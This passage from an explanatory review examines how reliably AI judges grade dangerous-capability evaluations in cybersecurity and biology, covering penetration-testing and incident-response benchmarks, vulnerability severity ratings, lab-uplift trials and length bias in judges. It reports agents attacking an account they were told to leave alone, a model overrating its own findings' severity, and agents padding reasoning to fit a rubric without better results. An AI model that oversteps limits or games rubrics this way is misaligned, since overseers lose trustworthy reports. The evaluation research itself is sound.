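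Pass-or-fail checks also don't measure partial progress. In preliminary tests for *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026), no agent captured the final flag in any of ten exercises, so every model would have scored zero. A crash also isn't enough to establish how much a flaw matters. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old bug that crashes FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to do anything more with it. A grader is still needed to assess partial progress, stealth, the quality of an agent's reasoning and much of a flaw's severity.

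The evidence is thinnest for written attack plans that contain no code. FUSE, the framework whose judge scored chemical and biological answers well above the experts' scores, also has a cyber pilot in which three models with access to tools work through six stages of an attack. Jin and colleagues call the pilot a limited feasibility check, and their three experts graded only the chemical and biological material. The judge's cyber scores have therefore not been checked against experts, and there is no reason to assume that they are too high by the same amount. RAND's HarmBench result doesn't fill the gap, because it concerns compliance.

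### Incident reports with a known answer

Judges match experts most closely on defensive work. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well agents investigate a computer after a break-in. The researchers set up ten cloud computers, attacked each one, and saved a copy of its disk. They call each scenario a range. An agent gets the disk copy and the alerts from a security product, then writes reports on the intrusion and the computer's weaknesses, along with a plan for cleaning up. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions can trigger an alert, so the agent has to search for the rest.

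The researchers staged the attacks, so they know what there is to find, and security experts turned this knowledge into 280 checkpoints. For detection, a report can earn up to three points per checkpoint: one for identifying the problem, one for citing specific evidence and one for attributing it to the right cause. For planning, it can earn one point for a correct fix and another if the fix is complete, which includes checking that it worked and considering its side effects. Three judges from three developers (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) score every checkpoint separately, and the final score is the average of the three.

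To test the judges, Wang and colleagues randomly chose 60 checkpoints covering all ten ranges. A security expert graded ten agents' attempts at each one, using the same rubric and without seeing the judges' scores. The Pearson correlation between the expert and the judges was 0.96, and the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.94. The mean absolute error was 0.15 points, which is 5% of the detection scale or 7.5% of the planning scale. The scores differed by at most one point on 98% of the checkpoints.

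The judges were slightly stricter than the expert, the opposite of the upward offset in FUSE and the petunia test. This may be because they were instructed to be strict, to credit only what a report explicitly states, and to quote it when justifying a score. The offset is at most 0.15 points, given the mean absolute error. Wang and colleagues find this strictness reassuring because it makes the judges less likely to overstate an agent's ability. That is sensible when evaluating a defensive tool, but not when testing for dangerous capabilities.

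The judges agreed less with one another than with the expert. Each pair of judges gave the same score on 72% to 75% of all checkpoints, with Spearman correlations of 0.86 to 0.87. Averaging could explain this if Wang and colleagues compared the expert with the three judges' average, which is the score the benchmark uses. If the graders' errors are independent, a fourth grader as noisy as the judges would correlate with their average at roughly 0.91, and a perfectly consistent one at roughly 0.97. The expert's correlation of 0.96 is within that range, but a single judge would probably have matched the expert less well.

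The scoring system also makes it easier for the judge to match the expert. An agent that misses a problem loses all three detection points, so many scores are probably either 0 or close to 3, and a wide spread of scores raises a correlation. It takes little expertise to tell a report that never mentions a backdoor from one that describes it and names the file. Deciding whether a clean-up plan is complete is harder, and more like grading a hazardous plan, but Wang and colleagues don't report agreement on planning separately. The study also used only one expert, so it has no expert ceiling, meaning a measure of how closely experts agree with each other, to compare the judge with.

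### Records of an agent's actions

Grading a record is harder than grading a report because the evidence may be in a few lines among thousands. Al-Kaswan and colleagues studied this with DeepRed, a set of ten capture-the-flag exercises. They used published solutions to divide each exercise into yes-or-no checkpoints, such as whether the agent had recovered a password. Four human raters then graded 60 records from three models, with two raters per record. Grading a record could take several hours at first, but later took less than one. Average kappa between raters was 0.78, which serves as the ceiling for the judges. The paper doesn't give the raters' professional backgrounds.

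The records were too long for a judge to read in full, so one model summarised each record and another graded the summary. The table shows the average kappa between the human raters and each combination of models.

| Judge | Summaries by Gemini 3 Flash | Summaries by GPT-4.1 Nano | Summaries by Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.38 | −0.26 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.71 | 0.57 | −0.33 |
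| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.66 | −0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.49 | 0.19 | −0.11 |

The best combination scored 0.72, close to the human ceiling, but that is probably slightly high because it is the best of 12 results on the same 60 records. The summaries mattered at least as much as the judge. Grok 4.1 Fast judged well with Gemini's summaries, but no judge did better than chance with Grok's own. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that weak summaries erase or distort the evidence. Erasure alone doesn't explain the negative kappas, because a judge that saw no evidence and always answered "no" would have a kappa of zero. Either the summaries misled the judges, or something else went wrong in the grading.

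*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) gave the judge tools to search the record of an agent's attempt instead of a summary. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 and tried to take control of part of a practice network of five Windows machines. It averaged 138 tool calls per attempt. Experienced penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, helped write a rubric that splits the job into yes-or-no criteria and graded three records. Thirteen models then each graded the same records five times.

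The study's main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's "yes" answers that the expert shares) with recall (the share of the expert's "yes" answers that the judge also gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best judge, with an F1 of 0.83, and it agreed with the expert on 85% of criteria. A judge that answered at random had an F1 of 0.49. Caldwell and colleagues say that similarly skilled testers always agreed when they graded the same record, which would put agreement between experts near 100%, well above the best judge's 85%.

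The criteria fall into three groups. Objectives concern what the agent achieved, such as reaching a particular machine. Stealth, which the paper calls operational security, concerns how quietly the agent worked. Tradecraft concerns how thorough the agent was and how it dealt with setbacks.

| Judge | Overall | Objectives | Stealth | Tradecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
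| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Ten of the 13 judges did better at grading objectives than stealth. The record usually shows whether an agent reached a machine, but a grader judging stealth has to know what each tool does in the background and who would notice. GPT-4.1 is a striking exception, but the agent also ran on GPT-4.1, so the result may not hold for other agents' records.

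These figures need some caution. Flash-Lite's overall score is higher than all three of its category scores, which can't happen if the paper calculated them the same way. F1 also depends on how many criteria the expert marked as met, and a noisy agent would meet few of the stealth criteria. With only three records, a few answers could change a category score a lot.

One criterion required the agent to leave a certain account alone. Some open-weight judges looked at only a few of the agent's more than 100 tool calls, didn't see the account, and marked the criterion as met, though a search would have shown that the agent had attacked it. It is much harder to confirm that something didn't happen than that it did. Other judges misread security jargon or added requirements. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 failed an agent for scanning too little, though the criterion only prohibited repeated scans.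 More specific wording fixed both kinds of error. The judges gave much the same answers in all five runs, so Caldwell and colleagues don't expect a majority vote to help much.

Shao and colleagues' CTFJudge goes furthest towards grading the quality of an agent's work, but it has no published check against human grades. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares a summary of the agent's record with a summary of an expert's solution, then scores six qualities, including technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The average of these scores is the "competency index". Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24 of the 50 exercises and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32, yet Pro had the higher index. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that Pro reasons in a more structured way. It could also mean that the judge gives higher scores to tidy records, and there is no way to tell without human grades. In each of the three examples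 the paper prints in full, all six scores are identical (1.0, 0.75 or 0), so the judge may sometimes be giving one overall rating six times.

### How severe is a vulnerability?

Security teams usually rate vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and Mythos Preview rates the severity of each flaw it reports. Carlini and colleagues had contractors review 198 of these reports by hand. The contractors gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. From this, Carlini and colleagues projected that the model's unreviewed findings included more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones. Tom's Hardware criticised this extrapolation.

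The 89% may overstate how well the model matches experts. Carlini and colleagues don't say whether the contractors chose a rating before they saw the model's. If they saw the model's first, the 89% measures how often they accepted it, rather than how often they would have chosen the same rating independently. Anthropic also sends its most severe findings for review first, so most of the 198 reports may have had similar ratings, which would make agreement easier.

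Later reviews were less favourable. By May 2026, six outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic itself had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real vulnerabilities but only 62.4% were high or critical. Exact agreement was therefore at most 62%, or 69% among the real vulnerabilities, compared with 89% in the earlier sample. The reviews covered no findings that the model rated medium or low, so they can't show how often it underrates a flaw.

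Help Net Security reports a smaller comparison by Echo, a software security company, that covers the full range. Echo took the 27 Mythos findings that had entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and compared the model's ratings with independent scores and with ratings from the software's maintainers.

| Source of rating | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
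| Independent scorers and maintainers | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The ratings matched for 13 of the 27 flaws. The model rated 13 of the others too high and one too low, for an average offset of just over half a level. Kappa, calculated from these counts, is about 0.16. A judge that rated every flaw "high" would have matched 16 of the 27, three more than Mythos Preview, and would have been within one level on 25. The contractors' 98% within one level is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

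In two of the largest errors, the model found a real flaw in the code but misjudged what an attacker would need to exploit it, which depends on how people install and run the software. The model rated one flaw critical because it could let an attacker interfere with other users' work, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The other attack required administrator-level access and would only have let the attacker read data. VulnCheck, another security company, lists related questions that maintainers are well placed to answer, such as whether an attacker can reach the flawed component and whether the flaw lies outside the project's security boundary.

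Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Apache Software Foundation as of 06/02/2026* (2026) compares the US standards agency's ratings with those of the open-source foundation. The two matched on 256 of 320 CVSS score components (80%). This figure isn't directly comparable with agreement on the final level, but it shows that perfect agreement is too much to expect. However, human disagreement alone would not explain why 13 of the model's 14 mismatches in Echo's comparison were in the same direction. The model's output also varies between runs. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, a security vendor's account of its own tests, reports differences of up to 30% in the number of findings and in their severity rankings.

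### Is cyber work easier to grade?

Agreement was high in SecRespond because someone already knew the answer, which made the grading easy. Its judges compared written reports with a checklist of what the attackers had done. They didn't run anything or examine the disks, so the agreement can't be explained by evidence in cyber work being checkable. Answers can be known in advance in biology too, as with the logs in TwistDNA, where the best judge's error was even smaller. Within cyber work, agreement was worst on severity, where neither the code nor a list of findings contains the answer.

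PentestJudge tests this idea better because it varies the criteria while keeping the judges and records the same. Most judges did better on objectives, where the record contains direct evidence, than on stealth. This supports the idea, but the small sample and the exceptions leave it uncertain.

A rival explanation is that SecRespond's judges were stronger. They were three leading models from 2026, while the judge in FUSE was a small model from 2024. Strength clearly matters to some extent. When DeepRed gave judges the same good summaries, kappa was 0.49 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 4.6's kappa fell to 0.38 when it had to rely on Nano's summaries. In PentestJudge, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Flash-Lite, one of the cheapest judges, came close to Sonnet 4 overall. Mythos Preview was more capable than any of these judges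 but still overrated severity, though it was rating its own findings.

The three judges in SecRespond also took the test as agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest planning score of all 23 models, at 31.5%, and the second-lowest detection score, at 54.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest scores on both. As judges, though, these two models agreed with each other about as well as either did with GPT-5.4 Pro. A model that is poor at investigating a break-in can apparently still grade an investigation if it has a list of what the investigator should have found.

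That suggests agreement was high mainly because the checklist made the items easier. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the checklist's effect, which would require giving the same judges the same reports with and without it. This matters for hazardous plans because nobody can write a complete checklist for an attack that nobody has seen before. If the attack consists of code, evaluators can run it against a realistic copy of the target. With only a written plan, the judge has to work out what access the attacker would need and whether the defenders would notice. These questions are similar to the ones about severity and stealth that judges got wrong.

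## How reliable are the experts' own scores?

Experts often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, even when other experts have worded the criterion to leave little room for opinion. How often they agree sets the expert ceiling for a judge, but experts can agree and still be wrong. A feasibility score for a hazardous plan is correct if it predicts whether the plan would work, and the published laboratory studies don't show how well experts' scores predict this.

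### Why experts give different scores

Some graders are stricter than others. In FUSE, one of the three experts was stricter than the other two. Detailed rubrics still allow such differences. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), a study of a system that writes laboratory protocols, uses a 100-point rubric that in one category deducts 1, 2 or 4 points for each defect. Two experts who found the same four defects could each deduct anywhere from 4 to 16 points. The study can't show how often this happens, because its experts reviewed and confirmed assessments that software had helped to prepare.

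Experts also disagree about what deserves credit. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a test of models on business cases, annotators wrote their own rubrics and graded a model's answer before they saw the automated rubric or the judge's score. They often disagreed with each other about how much partial credit an answer deserved. When they reviewed the judge's scores, they found 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable, even though those scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.54 with their own. The figures cover just ten assignments, but they show that people readily accept scores they wouldn't have given themselves.

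A grader's standards can also change over a long day or a long project. DeepRed's raters worked much faster on later records than on early ones. They may have become more skilled, or tired and less careful. Asking them to regrade a few early records at the end would show whether their standards had changed.

Another weakness of feasibility scores is that the expert has to predict the result of work that nobody has done. AISI's long-form tasks rely on a few such predictions. Pencharz and colleagues consulted a small set of experts to decide how much each requirement in a rubric affects the chance of success and where to put the feasibility threshold, but they would prefer a consensus from a larger group. Graders who follow the rubric faithfully will agree with one another, but they will also repeat any mistakes the first experts made.

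### Scores and explanations in the dangerous-goods study

Agreement between the same two experts can vary greatly depending on what they are asked. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, two specialists reviewed 100 of a judge's assessments. They rated their agreement with each score, from 1 to 5, and labelled each explanation precise, plausible or incorrect. Kappa between the two specialists was 0.79 for the scores and 0.12 for the explanations.

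Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measured agreement. For the scores, they used weighted kappa, which gives small differences little weight. The experts' weighted agreement was 96%, which they would have reached even if they had differed by one point on 61 of the 100 assessments. For the explanations, the researchers used ordinary kappa, which counts every disagreement in full.

Skewed labels lowered the second kappa further. One expert called 73% of the explanations precise and the other 78%, so chance agreement was close to their actual agreement of 66%. If all three labels had been equally common, chance agreement would have been 33%, and the same 66% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.49.

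Even so, the experts really did disagree about the explanations. One rated 27 of them less than precise and the other rated 22 that way, but the published percentages imply that only 8 to 15 got this rating from both. A developer fixing the judge's faulty explanations would have received quite different lists from the two experts.

### Yes-or-no criteria in law and finance

Breaking a rubric into simple yes-or-no criteria should reduce disagreement, but it doesn't remove it. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), built for Scale AI, contains 1,100 realistic law and finance tasks, each with 10 to 30 criteria written by professionals. Each criterion had to cover a single point, contain all the information a grader needed, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on the answer.

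To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and three language models grade answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. The table shows how well each grader agreed with the experts. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" labels.

| Grader | Kappa with experts | Macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
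| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the human expert on kappa and slightly lower on F1, so neither model was clearly better or worse than the expert. Haiku scored lower on both.

The experts agreed much more about the criteria than about the scores. When an independent expert reviewed each finished rubric, agreement on whether the criteria were valid was 93.9%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because this figure is a raw percentage while the one for scores corrects for chance, and because approving a colleague's criterion is easier than writing one. Still, they suggest that professionals can largely agree on what a good answer should contain but disagree about whether a particular answer contains it.

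Agreement also depends on what a criterion covers. DeepRed's raters had a kappa of 0.78 on yes-or-no checkpoints about what an agent had done, which is often visible in the record. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three annotators, not necessarily specialists, had a kappa of 0.62 with one another and between 0.60 and 0.70 with a judge. Agreement was high for the depth of expertise in a response and for how faithfully it followed a procedure, but only moderate for whether the response made things up. For two other qualities, agreement was so low that the researchers stopped treating the scores as numbers and used them only for description. An evaluator who reports a single overall kappa hides these differences, and the criteria with low agreement may be the ones that determine whether a hazardous plan would work.

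### Planning experiments

Of these studies, *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) comes closest to grading a scientific plan. The researchers gave AI agents a simulated chemical reaction and 20 mechanisms that might explain it. Each agent could choose up to five experiments to identify the correct mechanism. After each experiment, software showed the agent how well every mechanism fitted the results so far.

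Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored the agents' written reasoning from 0 to 2 on four steps. The researchers averaged the two scores, but neither judge scored its own reasoning. Two researchers with chemistry expertise then independently graded 60 samples of reasoning, six from each of ten models, on two of the steps, prediction and design. For prediction, they asked whether the agent had said how the results would differ between mechanisms. For design, they asked whether the chosen experiment would test the difference the agent had identified. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

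| What the graders scored | Expert with expert | Judges' average with each expert |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, single samples | 0.65 | 0.59 and 0.72 |
| Design, single samples | 0.73 | 0.41 and 0.54 |
| Prediction, averaged by model | 0.94 | 0.86 and 0.92 |
| Design, averaged by model | 0.60 | 0.58 and 0.82 |

On prediction, the judges agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. On design, they fell short of that level on single samples, even though averaging two judges removes some of the noise in their scores. This is possibly because a grader can find a specific prediction by reading the text, but has to work through the chemistry to tell whether an experiment would distinguish between two mechanisms. The intervals overlap, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

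Averaging six samples per model made the experts agree more on prediction, as expected when random errors cancel. On design, their agreement fell to 0.60, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.91. Ten models are too few to measure this expert ceiling, so it is unclear whether the judges, at 0.58 and 0.82, reached it.

When scores vary little, correlations can be low, as kappa can. In an earlier check on 30 samples, one of the paper's authors also graded how well the agents had updated their beliefs after each experiment. The correlation with the judges was only 0.28, although the average gap was 0.25 points on the two-point scale. Nearly all the agents did this step well, so there was little difference between samples to rank.

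### What "as good as another expert" means

If a judge agrees with an expert as closely as a second expert does, an evaluator short of experts could replace the second expert with the judge and get similar agreement. Agreement doesn't show that any of them is right, because they can all make the same mistake.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose an expert's score is the sum of a plan's true quality, an error that all experts share and an error that is the expert's own. If these three parts vary independently from plan to plan, with variances T, S and E, then

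correlation between two experts = (T + S) / (T + S + E)

correlation between an expert and true quality = √(T / (T + S + E))

Suppose the variance in an expert's scores is the sum of the variance from true quality (T), from errors all the experts share (S) and from the expert's own errors (E). With T = 4, S = 0 and E = 1, the experts' scores correlate at 0.80 with one another and 0.89 with true quality. With T = 1, S = 3 and E = 1, they still correlate at 0.80 with one another, but at only 0.45 with true quality. A judge that had learned the experts' mistaken belief from the same textbooks would agree with them equally well in both cases. Neither correlation would change if every expert scored too high or too low by the same amount.

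The only way to tell the two cases apart is to compare scores with outcomes. Kuroki and colleagues could do this because they had simulated the reactions and knew the right answers. Across the ten models, the judges' design scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with how often the model found the right mechanism, compared with 0.74 for their prediction scores. The judges agreed with the experts less on design than on prediction, yet their design scores tracked success at least as well. With ten models, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

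In a second experiment, the researchers told agents from nine models to work explicitly through the four steps. The average prediction score rose for every model, but the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.5 percentage points to a gain of 4.5, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The agents wrote more of what the rubric rewards, but their choice of experiments did not clearly improve. The experts didn't grade this second set of reasoning, so it is unknown whether they would also have scored it higher.

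### Paper scores and laboratory results

For biological plans, the equivalent test is to score protocols on paper and then try them in a laboratory. AISI has done some of this work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares non-experts who used leading models to write protocols for viral recovery, a procedure for producing a virus in the laboratory, with a group that had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used the models (interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI doesn't give the underlying rates, so this could mean a rise from 10% to 34% or from 50% to 82%.

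AISI scores protocols written by models in the same way as the petunia plans. To validate the scores, it had some of these protocols tested in a laboratory, and it reports that they proved feasible. But it doesn't say how many it tested, what scores they had, or whether higher-scoring protocols worked more often. Successes among high-scoring protocols would be encouraging, but to show that the threshold is in the right place, AISI would also need to know how often protocols that score below it fail. The results also depend on who does the work, since a skilled scientist may correct a mistake without thinking about it, while a novice would follow the protocol as written.

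A randomized trial provides laboratory results but no scores for written plans. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet, and the other half also had leading models without their safety classifiers. Staff tested the samples against fixed standards without knowing which group each participant was in.

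Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models did seem to help people get further, since the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But nobody graded a written plan from each participant, so the trial can't show whether a plan's score would have predicted who succeeded.

AISI's gain on paper was much larger than this small difference in the laboratory. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing the core tasks by 4.7, about 25% of the group using them would have finished, but the upper end of the trial's interval is only about 17%. However, the two studies had different tasks and different definitions of success, so the contrast doesn't prove that the paper scores were wrong. Neither study validates the scores. To do that, researchers would have to grade a set of plans before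 anyone tried them, then carry out both low-scoring and high-scoring plans as written.

### A mistake that experts shared

The trial also shows experts making similar mistakes about laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), to predict the trial's results in advance. The table shows the median predictions for two of the three groups they surveyed.

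| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists' prediction | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters' prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median virologist was much too optimistic about both groups of novices. The superforecasters came closer, although the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. Hong and colleagues had also been too optimistic when they planned the trial, assuming success rates of about 19% and 40%. Although these were forecasts of how people would do rather than scores for plans, an expert who estimates a plan's chance of success also has to imagine someone carrying it out, and could be too optimistic for the same reason. A judge that reproduced the virologists' median would have seemed well calibrated to experts but been wrong by the same amount.

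A written plan can reveal less about the likely outcome when success depends more on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. If they are right, good instructions matter more than those assessments assume, and scores of written plans should predict outcomes better. But a single success doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

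The trial's evidence on how much tacit skill matters is mixed. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that seeing a technique matters. But participants did better than expected at growing cells, which the researchers had thought would depend heavily on tacit skill, and 55% of the internet-only group succeeded. Participants did worse than expected at assembling DNA, which required them to choose the right fragments and reagents, and the models often gave them wrong ones. Hands-on skill can't fix a wrong choice of materials, but a grader with enough knowledge could notice the error in a written plan.

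## Do length, a confident tone or the author model sway the score?

Judges tend to score a text lower when it is full of hedges such as "may" and "appears to", even if its technical content is the same. Some judges, but not all, also score longer answers higher, and one has given unusually high scores to answers from its own model family. Nearly all the evidence comes from harmless material such as research papers and chatbot answers.

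An effect of length, confident tone or author model on the score is a bias only if it remains when the technical content is held fixed. A protocol's score should rise when someone adds two steps that were missing, but the judge has a length bias if the score also rises when someone restates the same steps in more words.

### Why a correlation with length isn't enough

Higher scores for longer plans are not evidence that a judge is biased, because a complete protocol is longer than one that skips steps. The rubric may even require length indirectly. In FUSE, Jin and colleagues give full marks for completeness only to answers that form a connected technical account with few gaps, which is hard to do briefly.

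Experts may also favour length, for good reasons or bad ones, so comparing the judge's preference for length with theirs is more informative than measuring the judge's alone. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kousha and Thelwall that made this comparison on academic research. In many fields, length and linguistic complexity were more strongly associated with ChatGPT's evaluations than with the experts'. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT favours length for its own sake, because its scores would also rise more steeply with length than the experts' if longer texts contained more errors and ChatGPT missed them.

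One way to investigate whether length or tone affects the score is to rewrite a text so that it says the same thing at greater length, more assertively or with more hedges, and have the judge grade both versions. Any consistent difference in score is then due to the rewriting, but it is hard to change the style without changing the content.

The other way is to model the scores statistically. The evaluator collects judge and expert scores for many responses, then estimates how the judge's score depends on length, tone and author model after controlling for the experts' score. This works on real plans without rewriting them, but unmeasured differences between the plans could still bias the estimates.

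A variant of the rewriting test uses pairs in which only one answer is correct. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, a 2026 study of judges that grade answers about images, defines length bias as the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is longer minus its accuracy when it is shorter. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes an extreme version that pairs a bare correct answer with a long, well-organised but wrong chain of reasoning by a strong model.

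### A statistical model of the score

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) sets out AISI's version of the statistical approach, which uses a regression model to predict each score from who graded the response and what the response was like. An evaluator can then compare author models and check the judge in the same analysis.

The simplest version looks only at the grader. Scores from 1 to 10 have an order, but the steps between them may not be equal, since a response might need to improve much more to go from 5 to 6 than from 9 to 10. The model therefore places every response on a continuous hidden scale and divides the scale into scores at a series of cutpoints, which it estimates from the data:

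log-odds(score above j) = φ − c_j

φ = β0 + β1 × grader

Here φ is the response's position on the hidden scale, and c_j is the cutpoint between score j and the next score up. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for the human, so the gap between them is 2β1. A positive gap means the judge is more lenient.

The next version adds the author model:

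φ = β0 + β1(grader) + β2 × author + β3(grader, author)

The β2 term measures how much better graders overall rate one model's responses than another's. The β3 term measures any extra preference a particular grader has for a particular author model. If a judge from family A prefers family A's responses by a wider margin than other graders do, the difference appears in β3 as a sign of self-preference.

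For length, Dubois and colleagues switch to pairwise comparisons and predict which response wins from the difference in length, with a separate length coefficient for each grader. They note that the same idea works for scores on a fixed scale. An evaluator of hazardous plans could add two terms to the equation above:

φ = β0 + β1(grader) + β2 × author + β3(grader, author) + β4(grader) × length + β5(grader) × hedges

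Length might be in thousands of words and hedges in number per thousand words.

Suppose the length coefficient, β4, is 0.8 for the judge and 0.3 for the experts, and a plan has a 30% chance of scoring above the feasibility threshold with either. Another thousand words would multiply the odds of passing by e^0.8, or about 2.2, with the judge, and by e^0.3, or about 1.35, with the experts. The plan's chance of passing would rise to 49% with the judge and 37% with the experts. The experts' increase may mean that longer plans are more complete, so only the judge's additional 12 points might indicate bias.

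The judge's length coefficient is hard to interpret without the experts' coefficient for comparison. If the longer answer in a pair is usually better, even a perfect judge will have a positive coefficient. In their pairwise example, Dubois and colleagues interpret a positive coefficient as a preference for longer answers regardless of quality, but their equation accounts only for which two models wrote the answers, not for how good each answer was.

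When the judge and the experts grade the same plans, the evaluator can also give each plan its own term in the equation. This term absorbs anything that affects both graders equally, including real quality, and leaves only the difference between their length coefficients. To tell whether the judge rewards length itself or misses the extra errors in long plans, the evaluator still has to rewrite the same plan at different lengths.

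Dubois and colleagues use Bayesian methods to estimate a range of plausible values for each coefficient. They advise evaluators to check first that adding a term improves the model's predictions, and then that the range for its coefficient excludes zero. An effect can pass both checks and still be trivial, so they also describe a band of values too small to matter, commonly set at roughly −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale. In the invented example, the difference of 0.5 between the judge and the experts is well outside that band.

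The model can also show why graders disagree. In one of the paper's examples, agreement among the graders is below zero on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. When Dubois and colleagues remove each grader's average leniency, agreement rises substantially, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness. However, all the paper's data are simulated, so the examples demonstrate the method but are not evidence of how real judges behave.

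### Experiments on length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers with the same content. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In other pairs, one answer used markdown, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the longer or formatted answer than the other one, from −1 (always chose the other answer) to +1 (always chose the longer or formatted answer).

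| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for the formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With only 50 pairs, the margin of error on the length figures could be as large as 0.28, depending on the number of ties. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer answer. The results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with no preference. The detailed results contradict a passage in the paper that describes a preference for shorter answers in all five models.

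Soumik also cut 25 answers short, so that the longer version really was more complete. All five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. So the judges that favoured padding could also recognise missing content, and testing them only on truncated plans would not have revealed their bias.

Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of the five judges, though for Llama the two effects were nearly the same. People might also find a formatted answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. On average they chose the formatted version 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Soumik made no such human comparison for length, so the length figures measure how far the judges departed from a tie, not from what experts would have chosen.

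In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, grade students' short answers to science questions. The model agreed less with the human grades when the researchers padded the answers with words meant to make no difference. Some of the padded answers may have become ungrammatical or changed in meaning, so the result may not apply to more skillful padding.

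Older findings also don't reliably apply to newer judges. Studies from 2023 and 2024 reported that judges favoured whichever answer came first. Soumik found almost no such preference, at most 0.04 in any of the five models.

None of these results shows how many points extra length would add to a plan's score. A judge that has to pick between two answers can consistently choose the longer one because of a tiny preference for length, but the same preference might be worth less than a point on a fixed scale.

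Some evaluators use several judges to protect against length bias. Wang and colleagues averaged three judges partly for this reason in SecRespond, their test of how agents investigate break-ins. Averaging reduces a bias that only one judge has, but not one that all three share.

### Experiments on confidence and hedging

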